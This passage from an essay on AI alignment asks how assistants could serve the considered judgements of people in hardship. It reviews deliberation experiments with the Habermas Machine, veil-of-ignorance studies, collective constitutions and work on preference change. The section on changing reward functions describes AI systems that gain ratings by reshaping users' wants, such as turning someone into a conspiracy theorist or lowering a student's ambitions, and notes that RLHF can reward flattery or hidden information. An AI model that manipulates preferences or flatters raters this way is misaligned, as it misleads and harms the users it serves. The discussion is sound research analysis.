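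The floor would correct any false belief the stallholder had about certificates, but it would not settle whether she should want one. Kazeev and Phan accept that educational advice could be judged by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic life, and they let the user's goal determine the measure. The stallholder wants a bigger business, so the assistant would pursue the goal her circumstances left her with. It would at least do so honestly, because Kazeev and Phan rule out lies even if they help. This would exclude exaggerating what certificates are worth, which a model might learn to do if it were rewarded whenever users finished a course.

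Lawfulness raises a harder problem for people in hardship. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2019 survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. They describe tolerance of such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and argue that AI advice on bribes and favours would help those institutions survive. They may be right about the long-term effect, but a parent who needs a hospital bed this week can't wait for institutions to improve, and well-connected families already know whom to call without an assistant's advice.

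### Can discussion produce considered judgements?

Citizens' assemblies bring together a small, representative group of people to discuss a public question. They are expensive, and research has found that some make opinions more alike while others drive them apart. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that people with more time, better organisation or more knowledge of the process can dominate.

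Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to make discussion quicker and fairer. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions for debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK. Most came from an online research platform, but one experiment used a demographically representative sample.

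Participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. The machine drafted statements intended to express common ground, and the group ranked them. Participants then criticised the winning statement, ranked the revised versions, and chose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision.

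The machine simulates an election before it shows anyone a statement. A language model writes many candidate statements, and a personalised reward model uses each participant's written opinion to predict how that person would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings. The researchers chose a rule that prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which avoids one weakness of the Borda count.

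To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

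Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it more only because they had worked on it, so another experiment included revised statements from a machine that had not seen the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower than the statements that used their criticisms.

Participants' own views also changed. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60. Agreement rose after discussion through the machine, but not when participants only read each other's opinions. In the representative sample, different groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues, and the researchers found no sign that bias in the AI explained this.

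These shifts were mostly towards the majority's position, even though the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. "Minority" here means the people in a group who held the less common opinion. They may have been rich or poor, so the result doesn't show whether disadvantaged participants gave way to better-off ones.

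A group can agree more without judging better. Suppose four people in the stallholder's village oppose a school for girls and one supports it. If the supporter gives up, the group's score rises from 60 to 100, just as it would if she had heard a good reason to change her mind. The machine also does nothing to correct false beliefs. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine relies on participants already being informed, and that another system would have to supply the facts.

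Taking part still takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some people may also stay away because AI is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology.

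There is some evidence that AI can help people who usually speak less. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that adding language models to mixed groups of Afghan men and women widened the range of ideas the women contributed. This is progress, although the group may not act on those ideas.

Researchers trained the Habermas Machine's reward model on participants' rankings and its writing model on statements participants rated highly. This taught the system to write statements that groups accept, which is a different skill from advising someone about work or school. To train an assistant on considered judgements, developers would have to run similar discussions about what good advice contains, then use the conclusions as training data.

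### Fair principles and public constitutions

Hiding people's position from them is another way to get judgements that depend less on their circumstances. Rawls proposed choosing a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether one would be rich or poor. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Across five studies, 2,508 people chose a principle to guide an AI assistant in helping a group where some members were better off than others. Some participants knew their position in the group, and others chose before finding out.

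Participants who didn't know their position more often wanted the assistant to put the worst-off first, and more often gave fairness as their reason. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when they could have gained by switching.

The veil makes it harder for people to favour themselves, but it doesn't change their experience or beliefs. Someone who has been taught that education is for boys could choose a fair way to share out evening courses and still see no reason to offer them to women. The experiments assigned people a position only for a short task, so they provide little evidence about disadvantages that last for decades.

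Work on publicly sourced constitutions has gone as far as training a model. The best-known example is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 US adults to propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations then trained a model on a constitution drawn from the principles with broad support. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and maths.

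This shows that public principles can shape a working model. But the participants voted on short statements without discussing them, so the project can't show whether reflection would have changed anyone's vote. Tessler and colleagues see the lack of discussion as a limit of voting platforms in general, because the reasons behind people's views can go unheard. Requiring broad support could also exclude a principle that matters a great deal to a few people, such as always mentioning financial aid.

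### When the AI changes what people want

A considered judgement may still change, and the AI itself may cause the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find that it would be unclear what an AI should do even if it knew exactly what a person wants now and how its actions would change those wants.

In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100. His ratings over three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

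Training on ratings could also reward an AI system for lowering people's hopes. A student might give a bad rating to an assistant that says college is out of reach. If the student then stopped wanting to go, later good ratings for help with easier goals could outweigh the bad one, and training would favour creating an adaptive preference.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose preferences count when a person's wants change:

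| Notion | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The preferences the person ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if the person later approves |
| Initial reward | The preferences the person started with | The AI may stop people changing their minds, or make their later selves unhappy |
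| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't aim to improve on that development, and may still influence people badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Preferences at the next step only | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, remains, and the AI is less capable |
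| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone must pick it, and satisfying it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Only what every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

They place standard RLHF closest to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore get a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. They class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. To show how that can go wrong, they adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition would push him into a life he then hates.

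Several of these notions would preserve the effects of the stallholder having missed school. An AI that served her initial preferences and first met her at thirty would judge everything that followed by her lack of interest in study. Natural shifts reward would do little better, because she lost interest without any AI being involved. ParetoUD would probably allow an assistant to mention the course, since hearing one sentence about it would do her almost no harm, whatever she wants. It would not allow the assistant to push her into enrolling if any version of her would object.

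The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also consider only the states of mind a person can still reach. The stallholder can no longer become the woman she would have been if she had gone to school at eleven, so even ParetoUD would not count that woman's preferences.

### Limits on how far an AI may change people

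*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to govern how. It proposes five constraints on an AI system. The system should:

- avoid deepening conflicts between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values
- lead to results that the person still endorses later
- change preferences only by a limited amount, and not too fast
- avoid worsening the factual errors that preferences rest on
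- keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want

To limit the amount of change, designers would compare a person's preferences with and without the assistant:

sum over time of the distance between preferences with the assistant and preferences without it ≤ a fixed limit

Suppose we could measure interest in studying from 0 to 100. An assistant tells one woman about a free course, and her interest rises from 10 to 40. Another assistant keeps telling a second woman that study isn't for people like her, and her interest falls from 40 to 10. Without the assistants, neither woman's interest would have changed. Both changes are 30 points, so a limit on the size of the change that stops the second assistant also stops the first.

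The other constraints might distinguish the two cases. If the discouraging assistant made false claims about courses, it would break the rule against factual errors. If it only appealed to her self-doubt, that rule might not apply, and she might later agree that giving up was sensible. Asking whether people eventually endorse the result therefore has the same weakness as asking whether they are content.

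*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that comparing people with how they would have developed without the AI is not enough when that development already reflects harm such as discrimination. An AI system may then need to intervene to protect a person's ability to choose. A different comparison could help, and the paper suggests a human tutor as one possible standard for education. By that standard, the first woman's new interest might count as normal development. But designers or institutions would have to choose the standard and set the limits, and the paper leaves both open. It offers a framework but does not test it on people.

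### When better circumstances would change the answer

More thought doesn't always change a choice made under hardship. Even if the tenant has a week to consider the offers, with every fact and a good adviser, they should still take $50 today. If someone pays their rent, they should choose the $60 without further reflection.

A considered judgement requires both reflection and freedom from pressing constraints, but the tenant would give one answer after reflecting with rent due and another if rent were not a concern. Which answer developers should use depends on their purpose. An assistant advising the tenant today should reason from the tenant's real situation, because advice suited to someone with no rent to pay would leave them in debt. Developers trying to learn how patient people in general want to be should not rely on a choice the tenant made because rent was due.

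The stallholder is a harder case, since money alone may not bring back a wish she lost years ago. *Constructive Alignment* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. Large international surveys find that differences between generations are closely linked to economic security, though they can't rule out other causes. If Inglehart is right, a new school might change little about what the stallholder wants but a great deal about what her daughter wants. Even a fair and well-informed discussion among today's adults would miss that change.

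None of these experiments on group discussion or the veil of ignorance compared the effect of reflection with that of a lasting improvement in people's lives. The payday study comes closer, but it covered only a brief change in people's finances and didn't ask them to reflect. There is therefore no direct measure of how much of a disagreement between rich and poor raters would remain if both had the same security and time to think.

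A system could in theory predict what the stallholder would want in better circumstances, but somebody would have to decide which circumstances to imagine. If developers imagined her with savings, a degree and a flat in the city, they would mostly be predicting what affluent people want. A more modest approach would remove one barrier at a time, for example by supposing that the course is free and that local employers hire women. Developers could also ask women from nearby villages who did go to school. These women know what schooling was worth to them, but they may have differed from the stallholder even before they went to school.

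People can also agree on what advice an assistant should give without agreeing on what they would want if their lives had gone differently. The stallholder and a woman who finished school might both accept that an assistant should mention a free course once to anyone with spare evenings. A group could discuss and revise a rule like this in an afternoon, and developers could train a model on it without predicting who the stallholder would have become.
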